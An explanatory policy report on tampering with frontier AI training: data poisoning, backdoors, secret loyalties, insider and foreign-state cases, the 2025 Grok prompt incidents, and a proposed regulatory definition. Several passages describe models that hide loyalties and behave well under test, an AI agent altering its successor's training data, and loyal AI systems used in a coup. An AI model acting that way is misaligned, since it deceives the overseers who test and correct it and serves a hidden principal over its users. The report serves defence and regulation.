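# Sabotage and foreign interference in the training of frontier AI models as a regulatory concern

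## How a frontier model is trained and what regulators rely on

Tampering with the training of an AI model means deliberately making a secret or unauthorised change to its data, training procedure or weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). The concern is greatest for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. An employee, contractor or executive might make such a change, or a foreign state might pay or compel someone to make it. The aim may be sabotage, so that the model fails or performs worse, or subversion, so that it serves the purposes of whoever changed it. Tampering is a particular concern for regulators because their rules rely largely on what developers test and report, and developers cannot report tampering they do not know about.

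A frontier model's behavior comes from training, not from rules that programmers write line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a long series of corrections. The model produces an output, the training software measures the mistake, and the software then adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons.

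The same experts note that the public and policymakers know little about how companies build their most advanced models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller record of a family of smaller language models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. The team released the data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The larger version has 32 billion weights and took about 56 days to train on 1,024 chips. The team estimates the cost at 2.75 million dollars, while a leading system costs hundreds of millions to develop from scratch. Olmo 3 is not a frontier model, but it went through the same main stages as the big commercial models.

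### Data and pre-training

Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Automatic rules removed spam, adult sites, pages of unsuitable length and pages in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion. Three rounds of removing duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion. The team then sorted the pages by topic, scored them for quality, and trained many tiny models on different mixtures to see which mixture worked best. It also added scientific papers, program code and encyclopedia articles. The final mixture came to about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). People could read only a tiny fraction of that, so software did nearly all the sorting. Some of that software was itself AI, such as Gemma, a Google model the team used to find papers containing private personal details.

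Many people have some influence at this point. Anyone who publishes a web page or a code repository may be writing training data, though without knowing whether it will pass the filters. The maintainers of public datasets decide what goes into them. Inside the company, an engineer can affect billions of pages at once by editing a filter rule or choosing the sample texts used to train the quality scorer to recognize good writing.

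Commercial developers draw on more kinds of sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a form the company completed for the European release of Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. It lists the sources as public archives, licensed collections, unnamed private data suppliers, Anthropic's own web crawler, users who allow their data to be used, employees trying out internal models, other AI models, and physical texts.

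In pre-training, the model learns to predict this material token by token. For frontier models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips; for Olmo 3, it took 47 of the 56 days. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

Anyone who writes the training program, chooses its settings or runs the machines can alter the outcome. This includes staff at outside companies, since some developers rent their computing power from specialised providers. It also includes AI agents, since an agent that writes code for training runs has some of an engineer's access. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering, cites Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all of his code contributions in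 December 2025. Banerjee and Aarne worry that an agent with aims of its own could interfere with the training of its successor, though they thought that the models of the time probably lacked the ability.

### Post-training

Post-training turns the base model into a model that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Developers often combine several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example prompts with good answers written by people or other models. In preference tuning, they give it pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and gets a score for each attempt. The score may come from a person, another model or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the result.

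Post-training uses far less data than pre-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's recipe has 2.1 million worked examples followed by 150,000 pairs. About 300,000 of the examples come from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with a chatbot. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates that all the post-training text comes to 180 gigabytes, less than one per cent of the 23.7 terabytes used for pre-training. This text strongly affects how the finished model treats its users, but Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet it less strictly than web text, because they expect trouble from the open internet and underestimate the risk from insiders, the people with legitimate access.

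People outside the company do much of the human work. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the report released with the model, Anthropic writes that it engages crowd workers through data-work platforms. These workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Other firms sell expert knowledge. One is Mercor, which, according to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, recruits specialists in fields from interventional radiology to corporate law and pays its contractors more than 1.5 million dollars a day. According to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human Jobs*, which draws on reporting by New York Magazine, Mercor's clients include OpenAI and Anthropic, and the company does not tell its workers whose model they are training. The developer may also know little about the workers, even though the grades they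 give to answers may shape its model.

Developers also use other AI models to write example answers and practice problems for training, which saves human labour. Anthropic reports that some of the artificial data for Claude Opus 5 came from its own unreleased models. If someone had altered a model that writes training examples, the model that learns from them could take on the alteration.

### Checkpoints, testing and release

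Developers save checkpoints throughout training so that they can resume after a crash. Checkpoints also let researchers see when a behaviour first appeared. *Represented but misread* (2026), for instance, compared the base version of OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, with copies saved after each of three post-training steps, and followed a change from one step to the next. But anyone with permission to overwrite a checkpoint file can replace it with a different model, regardless of what happened in training.

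Testing goes on alongside training. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Claude Opus 5 itself, with help from outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute. Unless the system card notes an exception, the results are for the final snapshot with safeguards in place. For chemical and biological risks, the company also ran automated tests on earlier snapshots and on a version without safeguards. The staff who choose the tests, run them and score the answers can change what others believe about a model without altering the model itself.

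For release, the developer connects the model to an interface, content filters and tools such as web search, and may run the system in a cloud company's data centres. Developers often keep fine-tuning after release because this updates the model without the expense of repeating pre-training. The model that customers use in December may therefore differ from the one that the developer tested in July. Both the staff who prepare updates and the operators who host the system have a chance to change it after the main tests are over.

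### Why a change to the data is hard to see

Security specialists divide their work into three aims. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and a thief who copies a model's weights breaches it. Availability means that a system works when people need it, and an attacker can breach it by flooding a data centre with traffic until the service fails. Integrity means that a model, its data and its training systems are free from secret or unauthorised changes. One violation of integrity is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only under a condition they chose.

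These examples come from Banerjee and Aarne, who argue that integrity gets less attention than availability or confidentiality. An outage immediately costs a developer revenue, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent one. For confidentiality, the research organisation RAND has published a detailed study of how to protect model weights. Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable guide for integrity.

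The response to a breach at Mercor in March 2026 suggests that attention goes to confidentiality. A group calling itself Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of the firm's data, and Mercor linked the intrusion to the open-source project LiteLLM. Meta paused its work with Mercor, reportedly because it feared the theft had exposed how developers build their models. Kannegieter treats the breach as a loss of valuable secrets and adds that it is unclear exactly what leaked. But an intruder who can copy a supplier's files can sometimes also change them, and a developer that checks only what was stolen will not find out whether files were changed.

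Tampering with training data is difficult to detect. A reviewer of a conventional program can compare the old and new versions, see which instructions differ and work out what the new ones do. Training data contains no such instructions. An altered document is one among billions, and its effect appears only after training has adjusted a vast number of weights in response to all of them. A reviewer cannot read a meaning off any single weight. Comparing the weights before and after a training step does not reveal tampering either, because legitimate training also changes them at every step.

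Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of up to 13 billion weights. Those were small models in a controlled study, so the number may not hold for a frontier system. But Olmo 3's pre-training mixture drew on 3.87 billion documents, and checking a sample of a collection that size would very probably miss 250 malicious ones.

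The Atlantic Council think tank's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* concludes that access controls, monitoring and encryption address many risks to AI data, but that access controls and encryption do not address poisoned training data, which requires filtering. These two measures keep outsiders away from stored data, but they protect a bad document that came in through normal channels just as well as a good one. The think tank therefore also recommends that organisations check the security practices of all their suppliers.

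### What a regulator sees

A regulator of frontier AI rarely watches any of this happen. It works mainly from documents, and the developer writes most of them.

The broadest document regulators rely on is the safety framework, a company's published plan for managing risks as its models become more capable. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Companies usually publish test results in a model report, such as the system card for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover all its current models together, and keeps a separate compliance framework for the rules of California and the European Union. In an incident report, a developer tells an authority about a security breach or a harmful failure. Sometimes an outside auditor or a government institute examines the model or the company's procedures, with as much access as the law or the developer gives it. In early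 2026 most of these practices were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them compulsory.

This evidence has limits even when nobody has tampered with anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the world. It adds that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. Outsiders learn even less about the training data. *Claude Opus 5*, AIAL's independent evaluation of Anthropic's training summary, found that the company describes its data mostly at a high level. For example, Anthropic does not name its private suppliers and discloses only that their data covers "diverse domains and content types". Trade secrets are a fair reason to withhold some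 details, but a regulator could not use that description to trace any particular document.

The system card goes further than the summary, with sections on a review of the training data and on analyses of the model's internal workings, and it includes some results from outside testers. But those testers examined a model that the developer gave them, and the rest of the card describes the model as the developer understands it. A company can do all of this honestly and carefully and still be wrong about its own model. If somebody altered the model without the company's knowledge, the company's framework, test results and reports may be unreliable.

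## What counts as tampering with training

Under Banerjee and Aarne's definition of integrity, a deliberate change to a model can count as tampering if it is either secret or unauthorised. Computer security defines tampering more narrowly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *tampering* covers only an "intentional but unauthorized act" that modifies a system, its intended behaviour or its data. A secret change by someone with full permission to make it, as a chief executive might have, could therefore count as tampering under the first definition but not the second.

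Tampering can be well-intentioned. An engineer who skips a review to fix what she believes is a fault has made an unauthorised change, even if the fix works. Sabotage and subversion are narrower terms for tampering done with a particular aim, and a developer is much more likely to notice some forms of them than others.

### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne's examples of sabotage include making a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own or more expensive to run. They leave aside attacks on the training machinery, such as bugs that slow a developer down, though they consider such attacks quite plausible. A regulator would want to know about both kinds of attack.

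Ordinary testing should reveal most sabotage of the model itself. Developers measure performance with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and a model that has become worse at mathematics will score lower on the mathematics tasks. Banerjee cautions, in an essay on the same subject, that a saboteur might harm a model's performance in real work without lowering its benchmark scores, and that a developer who sees a drop may not be able to find the cause. Sabotage can also falsify measurements. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings.

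A subverted model may still perform well while serving whoever tampered with it, so benchmark scores are little help in detecting the tampering. Banerjee and Aarne describe three kinds of subversion, from least to most sophisticated: broad political bias, backdoors and secret loyalties.

Banerjee and Aarne worry least about political bias, such as a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party across many subjects. An evaluator can find such a slant by repeatedly asking the model about sensitive topics, because the slant does not depend on any special condition. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built tests for political bias. But a slant does not prove that anyone put it there, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Banerjee and Aarne also expect a slant to be harder to remove than to detect, since a developer can rarely trace it to particular documents.

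The condition that sets off a backdoor, called the trigger, may be a phrase or a sign of where the model is running. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain mark on the battlefield and then fails to attack. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the model behaves well unless a test contains the trigger.

The attacker faces a trade-off, however. Banerjee doubts that a backdoor affecting all American software projects would get through testing before release, because testers would probably set it off. A backdoor with one obscure trigger would be harder to find but would do harm only in the few places where that trigger appears.

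Banerjee and Aarne say a model has a "sophisticated secret loyalty" when it works towards an attacker's goals in many different situations, without a trigger, and adapts its behaviour to avoid detection. The attacker might use the same training methods as for a backdoor, so the two differ mainly in how capable the model is. In their 2026 report, they judged that models could not yet do this but might be able to in the near future.

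### Secret loyalties

Kwon and colleagues (2026) use the term more broadly in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. According to their summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors, users or other affected parties. The actor, which they call the principal, could be a state, a company, an executive or anyone else with the means and motive to compromise a model.

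Secret loyalties can be classified on two scales. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects what the model does, from only when it receives a specific signal to every conversation, where it looks for opportunities to act on the loyalty. Action space breadth is the range of things the model may do for whoever it secretly serves. A model at the narrow end takes one fixed action, such as inserting a particular flaw into a program, while one at the broad end chooses whatever would help most.

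A loyalty can be active in few situations but allow many kinds of action, or the reverse. A model might act on it only after receiving a password, but then use its own judgement about how to help its principal. Another might do only one thing, such as recommend the principal's products, but do it whenever the subject comes up.

This definition overlaps with the three grades. A backdoor that inserts a flaw for the benefit of a foreign intelligence service is also a narrow secret loyalty. One that makes the model produce nonsense is not a loyalty, because it has no principal. A political slant can also be a secret loyalty if someone trained it into the model to help a government and concealed that purpose. A regulator who asks developers to report "backdoors" and "secret loyalties" separately should therefore expect some cases to fit both.

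Researchers have trained narrow loyalties into small models, and auditors who could only question those models failed to tell them from ordinary ones. Kwon and colleagues consider it an open question whether current methods could produce broader loyalties. Testers have more chances to notice a broad loyalty, but a model that decides for itself when to act on one might also recognise a test and behave well.

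An attempt to install a loyalty might also go wrong in a way that ordinary tests would reveal. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee imagines someone who wants a model to favour North Korea on a few subjects but ends up with one that supports authoritarian governments in general. He sees little evidence that such accidents would stop an attacker, since the loyalties in two recent studies worked as intended.

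One advantage for defenders is that a model's loyalty must be to somebody. Banerjee estimates that about 25 people, mostly senior officials and company leaders, deserve the closest attention as possible principals, or between 500 and 2,000 if all technical insiders are included. Testers can check how a model treats each of them, but a benchmark that never mentions these people will not help find a loyalty to them.

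### Theft, error and open policy

An intruder who replaces the model that customers use with an altered version has tampered with it, but one who only steals a copy of the weights has not, because the original still behaves as before.

Honest mistakes fall outside the definition because nobody intends them. Training often has effects that no one planned. In one experiment that Banerjee describes, researchers trained models only on examples of insecure program code, and the models then produced text endorsing violence and the enslavement of humans by AI. A developer who did this by accident could end up with a dangerous model but would not have tampered with it. Only the change itself has to be intentional, so an employee who secretly alters the training data has tampered with the model even if the effect is quite different from the one they wanted.

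Developers also decide openly how their models should behave, and some publish these decisions in a model specification. A specification might say that the model will favour the company's own products. Kwon and colleagues call this an overt loyalty and think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with it. Customers who dislike an open policy can object or choose another model.

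The boundary is less clear in practice. Banerjee and Aarne argue that human organisations already blur the difference between editorial standards and enforced loyalty, and compare AI developers with news networks, which enforce editorial policies. A published policy also doesn't reveal changes made outside it. DiResta, in *We’re all trying to find the guy who did this*, proposes that companies disclose each time they manually adjust a model's behaviour in response to the news, a regulator's inquiry or an executive's decision. A regulator could then compare a company's general policy with the changes it made.

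### Secret changes and unauthorised changes

Whether a change is unauthorised depends largely on the developer's own rules about who may make it. A company that lets every engineer edit training data without review will have very few unauthorised changes. A regulator who relies on this test must therefore also require the developer to write down who may change what.

A change to training is secret in the relevant sense if its purpose, or its expected effect on the model's behaviour, is hidden from people who need to know. These people include the developer itself when a rogue engineer makes the change, and are outside auditors, regulators and users when the developer's whole leadership supports it. Developers keep almost everything about frontier training secret from competitors, and that alone is not tampering.

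Suppose a chief executive orders a small team to train the company's model to take his side in political disputes, and tells nobody else. He may well have the authority to direct training. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. If he has that authority, his order might not be tampering under NIST's definition. Whether his authority extends to deceiving customers depends on company law and internal rules. The secrecy test is simpler to apply here. The change is tampering because he hid the model's loyalty from auditors and users.

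An employee can also make a change openly but without permission. An employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this in February 2025, but changed the model's instructions rather than its training.

### The Grok episodes of 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, briefly ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. He said the employee thought the change would help and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). The change wasn't secret, since xAI let users read Grok's prompt and several of them spotted the new line.

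Changing a system prompt is not tampering with training, because it does not alter the model's weights. The company can reverse the change quickly, but it can affect users in similar ways. An attacker could also combine the two. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor.

A more serious case followed in May, when Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions on X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's statement that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. xAI said the change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, broke its policies. CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok’s unprompted white genocide mentions* reported that xAI blamed a "rogue employee" but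 did not identify the person.

According to Newsday, xAI acknowledged that the change had circumvented its code review process, promised extra checks and published Grok's prompts. In those prompts, xAI instructed Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. That instruction is an editorial policy, and it is not tampering, since xAI disclosed it.

If xAI's account is right, the May change was unauthorised and stayed secret until Grok's replies exposed it. But that account comes from the company itself. Grok's replies show that its behaviour changed, and xAI's statement gives the time and general content of the instruction. Neither establishes who wrote the instruction or what they hoped to achieve.

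The July episode may have involved no deliberate change. Users noticed that Grok 4, xAI's new model, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. In *Grok*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes asking the model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model searched X for Musk's posts and answered "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for Grok's earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison instead asked whom "one" should support, the model gave a long comparison of the arguments.

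Willison found no instruction that explained this. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which included an instruction to look for sources from all sides on controversial questions. His best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked to Musk when asked for its opinion. He thought there was a good chance nobody intended this. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction not to take answers from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

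Deliberate training is still possible even though the system prompt contained no such instruction, because training would leave no trace in the prompt. Only xAI had the records that could settle the matter. Kwon and colleagues use the case to illustrate what an undisclosed loyalty could look like, "whether deliberate or not", and do not claim that anyone trained the behaviour in. They also write that the model consulted one person's views "systematically", but Willison's few trials cannot show that. On this evidence, the July episode does not meet their definition of a secret loyalty, because nobody has shown that anyone caused it on purpose.

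### Outsiders, governments and AI agents

Either test is harder to apply to an outsider who puts pages on the public web to influence a model. This person doesn't break into anything. The developer's own software collects the pages, and nobody at the company has approved or forbidden them individually. This is tampering because the purpose is hidden. Intent to influence is not enough, since many people write to influence readers, and some now write for chatbots as well.

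The Pravda network consists of about 150 Russian websites that have published millions of articles in a form suited to the programs that collect text for AI. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed a model's behaviour. In one preliminary study, only 5 per cent of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. The few references to Pravda sites were almost all in answers to narrow questions on which little reliable information existed. The study still gives a regulator reason to watch the network.

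Pliny the Liberator, a security researcher who publishes ways around chatbots' safeguards, had a clearer effect. xAI trained Grok 4 on data from X, which contained many of his posts. Banerjee reports that a short prompt associated with Pliny was then enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee does not think Pliny intended this. If he is right, Grok 4 acquired something that worked like a backdoor without anyone tampering with it. If Pliny had written the same posts for that purpose, they would have been data poisoning, and a regulator who examined only the data could not tell the two cases apart.

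Suppose a state lawfully orders a developer in its own country to train its model to repeat official positions. The change is authorised, because the developer is both permitted and legally required to make it. It is also not foreign interference, which covers only states other than the developer's own. The change is an open policy if the law is public and the developer explains how it complies, but if the order also requires silence, the model has an undisclosed loyalty to the state. Kwon and colleagues include states among the possible principals and make no exception for lawful orders. However, a domestic regulator might have trouble acting on such a loyalty, because it belongs to the state that gave the order.

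States can also influence models openly through what they buy. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that US procurement guidelines require political neutrality, though they concede that judgements of neutrality are partly subjective and easily become politicised. A developer that retrained its model to meet such a published requirement would not be tampering, even if critics thought the result was biased.

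Finally, an AI agent might alter the data from which its successor will learn. If an employee told it to, the employee did the tampering, using the agent as a tool. Banerjee expects attackers to use AI in this way, because a secret loyalty would probably be too difficult for one researcher to install without AI help. An AI system can also keep serving a person's purpose after that person has gone. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how small groups might use AI to seize power, warns that secretly loyal systems could pass their loyalties on to later generations.

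An agent that acts on no human's behalf is harder to classify, because it is unclear what "deliberate" means for a machine. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memorandum on AI in US government agencies, avoids this problem by describing an insider as someone with authorised access whose actions can damage national security, whether or not they intend harm. Most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI models. A rule about training would have the same gap if it covered only people.

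Apollo Research cautions that bad behaviour in deliberately difficult tests does not mean models will act the same way in use. A regulator can still write the rule without settling what an agent intends. A developer can check whether the agent changed data that its instructions told it to leave alone, and whether it left a change out of its report. The developer should treat either as tampering. Mislabelling some examples during permitted work is an error if the agent's report is accurate.

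### A definition for regulators

A regulator could define tampering as a deliberate change to a model's training data, training procedure or weights, by a person or an AI system, that meets at least one of two conditions:

- The developer's written rules did not permit the change.
- Whoever made or ordered the change concealed its purpose, or its expected effect on the model's behaviour, from people responsible for checking the model inside or outside the company.

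A change made by an AI agent would count as deliberate if the agent broke its instructions or hid the change. A separate rule could apply the same two conditions to changes to system prompts, and it would cover the Grok changes of February and May.

This definition covers tampering by anyone. By contrast, the US defence procurement clause *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022) covers sabotage and subversion by "an adversary", a word that fits a foreign intelligence service better than a company's own chief executive.

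Some cases remain unclear. An outsider's purpose may be impossible to prove from the pages they published. A company may disclose a policy too general for anyone to predict a particular change from it, and a regulator would have to decide how much detail is enough. A developer might also discover that its model accidentally favours the chief executive, and decide not to tell anyone. This is not tampering under the definition, because nobody deliberately changed the model, but users are no better off than if someone had. A regulator would need to impose a separate duty on developers to report such discoveries.

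## Insiders and foreign states: motives and recorded cases

Most publicly known cases of insiders or foreign states targeting AI companies involve stolen information. Two involve tampering with Chinese developers' training. ByteDance accused a former intern of sabotaging its training work, and a security researcher reported that text he had planted online gave a DeepSeek model a hidden weakness. No public case shows a foreign state changing a frontier model's behaviour.

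Banerjee and Aarne compare possible attackers by their motives, their access, their constraints and what discovery would cost them. They consider states the most likely to tamper with a frontier model and insiders moderately likely. They are less worried about criminals who want money, because ransomware and stolen weights pay better than an altered model. A similar comparison for five kinds of attacker looks like this:

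| Attacker | Motive | Access | Constraints | Cost of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggrieved employee | A personal grievance | Code, data or training runs | Works alone, within their own permissions and skills | Dismissal, a lawsuit, prosecution |
| Recruited employee | Money, ideology or pressure | The same, with outside help | Contact with the recruiter can leave evidence | Prison, the end of a career |
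| Executive | Power, money or conviction | Can override controls and influence reviews | Still needs staff to do the work | Loss of position, prosecution, damage to the company |
| Foreign intelligence service | Military or economic advantage | Break-ins, recruits, suppliers | Has many other targets and few unpublished software flaws to exploit | Diplomatic damage, sanctions, retaliation |
| Outsider without access | Politics, publicity or curiosity | Public pages that developers may collect | Cannot control whether the text gets past the filters | Often little, though terrorists risk prosecution or military retaliation |

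### A grievance at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, says an intern altered code to disrupt the training of its AI models. *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (Xu, 2024) dates the alleged tampering to June and July 2024. The company dismissed the intern in August and, in an internal notice that November, attributed his behaviour to frustration over how his team allocated resources. Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* names him as Tian Keyu, whom Chinese media identified as a postgraduate student at Peking University.

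Tian repeatedly denied any wrongdoing during the company's investigation, according to Chen in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million dollars) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. On 25 November 2024, a Beijing court agreed to hear the case. There seems to be no public judgment, so the accusation is still one side's account.

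The scale of the damage is also uncertain. Chinese social media carried rumours that the incident involved more than 8,000 chips and caused losses of millions of dollars. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) reported that ByteDance called these figures exaggerated and said the interference had not affected its online services or other commercial projects. The company had reason to understate the damage in public and to overstate it in court.

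Tian was evidently a capable researcher. Shortly after ByteDance sued him, a paper he wrote as first author won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to Yicai Global's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award*. The department where he had worked published the paper jointly with Peking University. If the accusation is true, he sabotaged a team for which he was doing valuable work, and a background check would probably not have predicted a quarrel over resources.

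The alleged tampering sabotaged the training work, and nobody has claimed that it put a hidden behaviour into a finished model. Such sabotage wastes computing time, which gives colleagues a reason to look for the cause. An employee who wanted a model to misbehave after release would instead try to make its training look normal.

### Employees who work for someone else

States have recruited employees of technology companies before. In 2022 a US jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. He received 42 months in prison. Prosecutors also accused a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, of helping Saudi officials, but he left the country before they could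 charge him.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have warned their staff about similar approaches. The same Wall Street Journal report describes an OpenAI training scenario in which a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and turns out to be a spy.

The best-documented theft from an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over roughly a year, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models. Several months after he started copying, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, which proposed to build systems for training large models. The company wrote of Google's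 computing platform in one document that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The espionage charge required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of this. After the jury's verdict, the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* had described the theft as being for China's benefit.

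On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October, the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the sanctions covered five Chinese entities.

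Ding's remaining convictions are for theft, and the link to the Chinese state is unproven, though some press accounts that autumn still said he had stolen for China. He was not charged with altering anything at Google.

The sentence also matters for deterrence. Banerjee and Aarne think that severe legal consequences discourage some insiders. Each theft count against Ding carried up to ten years in prison, and a term of less than a year, for copying files over roughly a year, is a much weaker deterrent.

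In another pending theft case, the US Department of Justice announced the indictment of three engineers who allegedly conspired to steal trade secrets from Google and other firms (*Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*). Prosecutors say the engineers transferred confidential data to unauthorised places, including Iran.

### The recording device at OpenAI

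At the end of September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Someone had installed it about two days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The company concluded that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineering lead, was probably responsible. It dismissed him and referred the matter to the FBI.

Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that Alfozan was not charged with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

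Prosecutors have left his motive open. In October they wrote that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both (AFP, *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case*, 2026). In a November filing they alleged that he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government and had uploaded some recordings to Dropbox (Engadget, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). A Reuters investigation carried by NDTV reported that a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, though this was not necessarily an attempt to recruit him as a spy.

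That same month, however, prosecutors conceded that they knew of no evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign state, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At a hearing on 24 November, Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said.

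At the hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI. David Rizk, another of his lawyers, expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

Even if every allegation is true, this case involved only listening and copying. An engineer who copies documents for a foreign government might also be able to change code for it, but neither the charge nor the reported evidence concerns any change to OpenAI's models.

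### Executives

There is no public case of an executive secretly training a model to serve them. The concern rests on the power executives hold and on what executives in other industries have done. Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as examples of concentrated power without accountability. Volkswagen is the closest comparison, because a backdoored model could pass its tests in much the same way as the company's cars, which had software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them.

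Forethought argues in its report on AI-enabled coups that the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of secret loyalties, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. At present, a chief executive who wants a secretly loyal model needs engineers to build it, and any of them could refuse or tell someone. That check would disappear if AI systems replaced the engineers and obeyed only the chief executive.

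The executive could then order these systems to give the next generation of models the same loyalty, without any other human knowing. Each generation would pass it on, until the armed forces were using loyal models that could carry out a coup. The threat of punishment would deter only an executive who expected to fail, since one who succeeded would control the people responsible for imposing it.

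Forethought published this argument in April 2025. The argument depends on AI becoming far more capable than the models of that time, and on governments and armies giving such systems important work. Forethought makes no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. It suggests the most likely culprit would start with more modest aims, and might act from ambition, ideology or a belief that someone worse would otherwise win. It thinks starting countermeasures early could make the risk very low.

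The most useful point in the argument for a regulator is that a developer is harder for its own leader to subvert when retraining its models requires the cooperation of many employees. That protection weakens as AI agents take over more of the research, even if the leader has no bad intentions.

### Foreign intelligence services

A foreign service can recruit an employee or break in from outside, and several recent intrusions show that outsiders can get in. According to the Reuters investigation, a hacker broke into OpenAI in 2023 and took details about GPT-4. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts with the help of an Anthropic model. They reached some internal systems, including the company's main code repository. In October, another start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached channels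 where employees discussed sensitive details of models.

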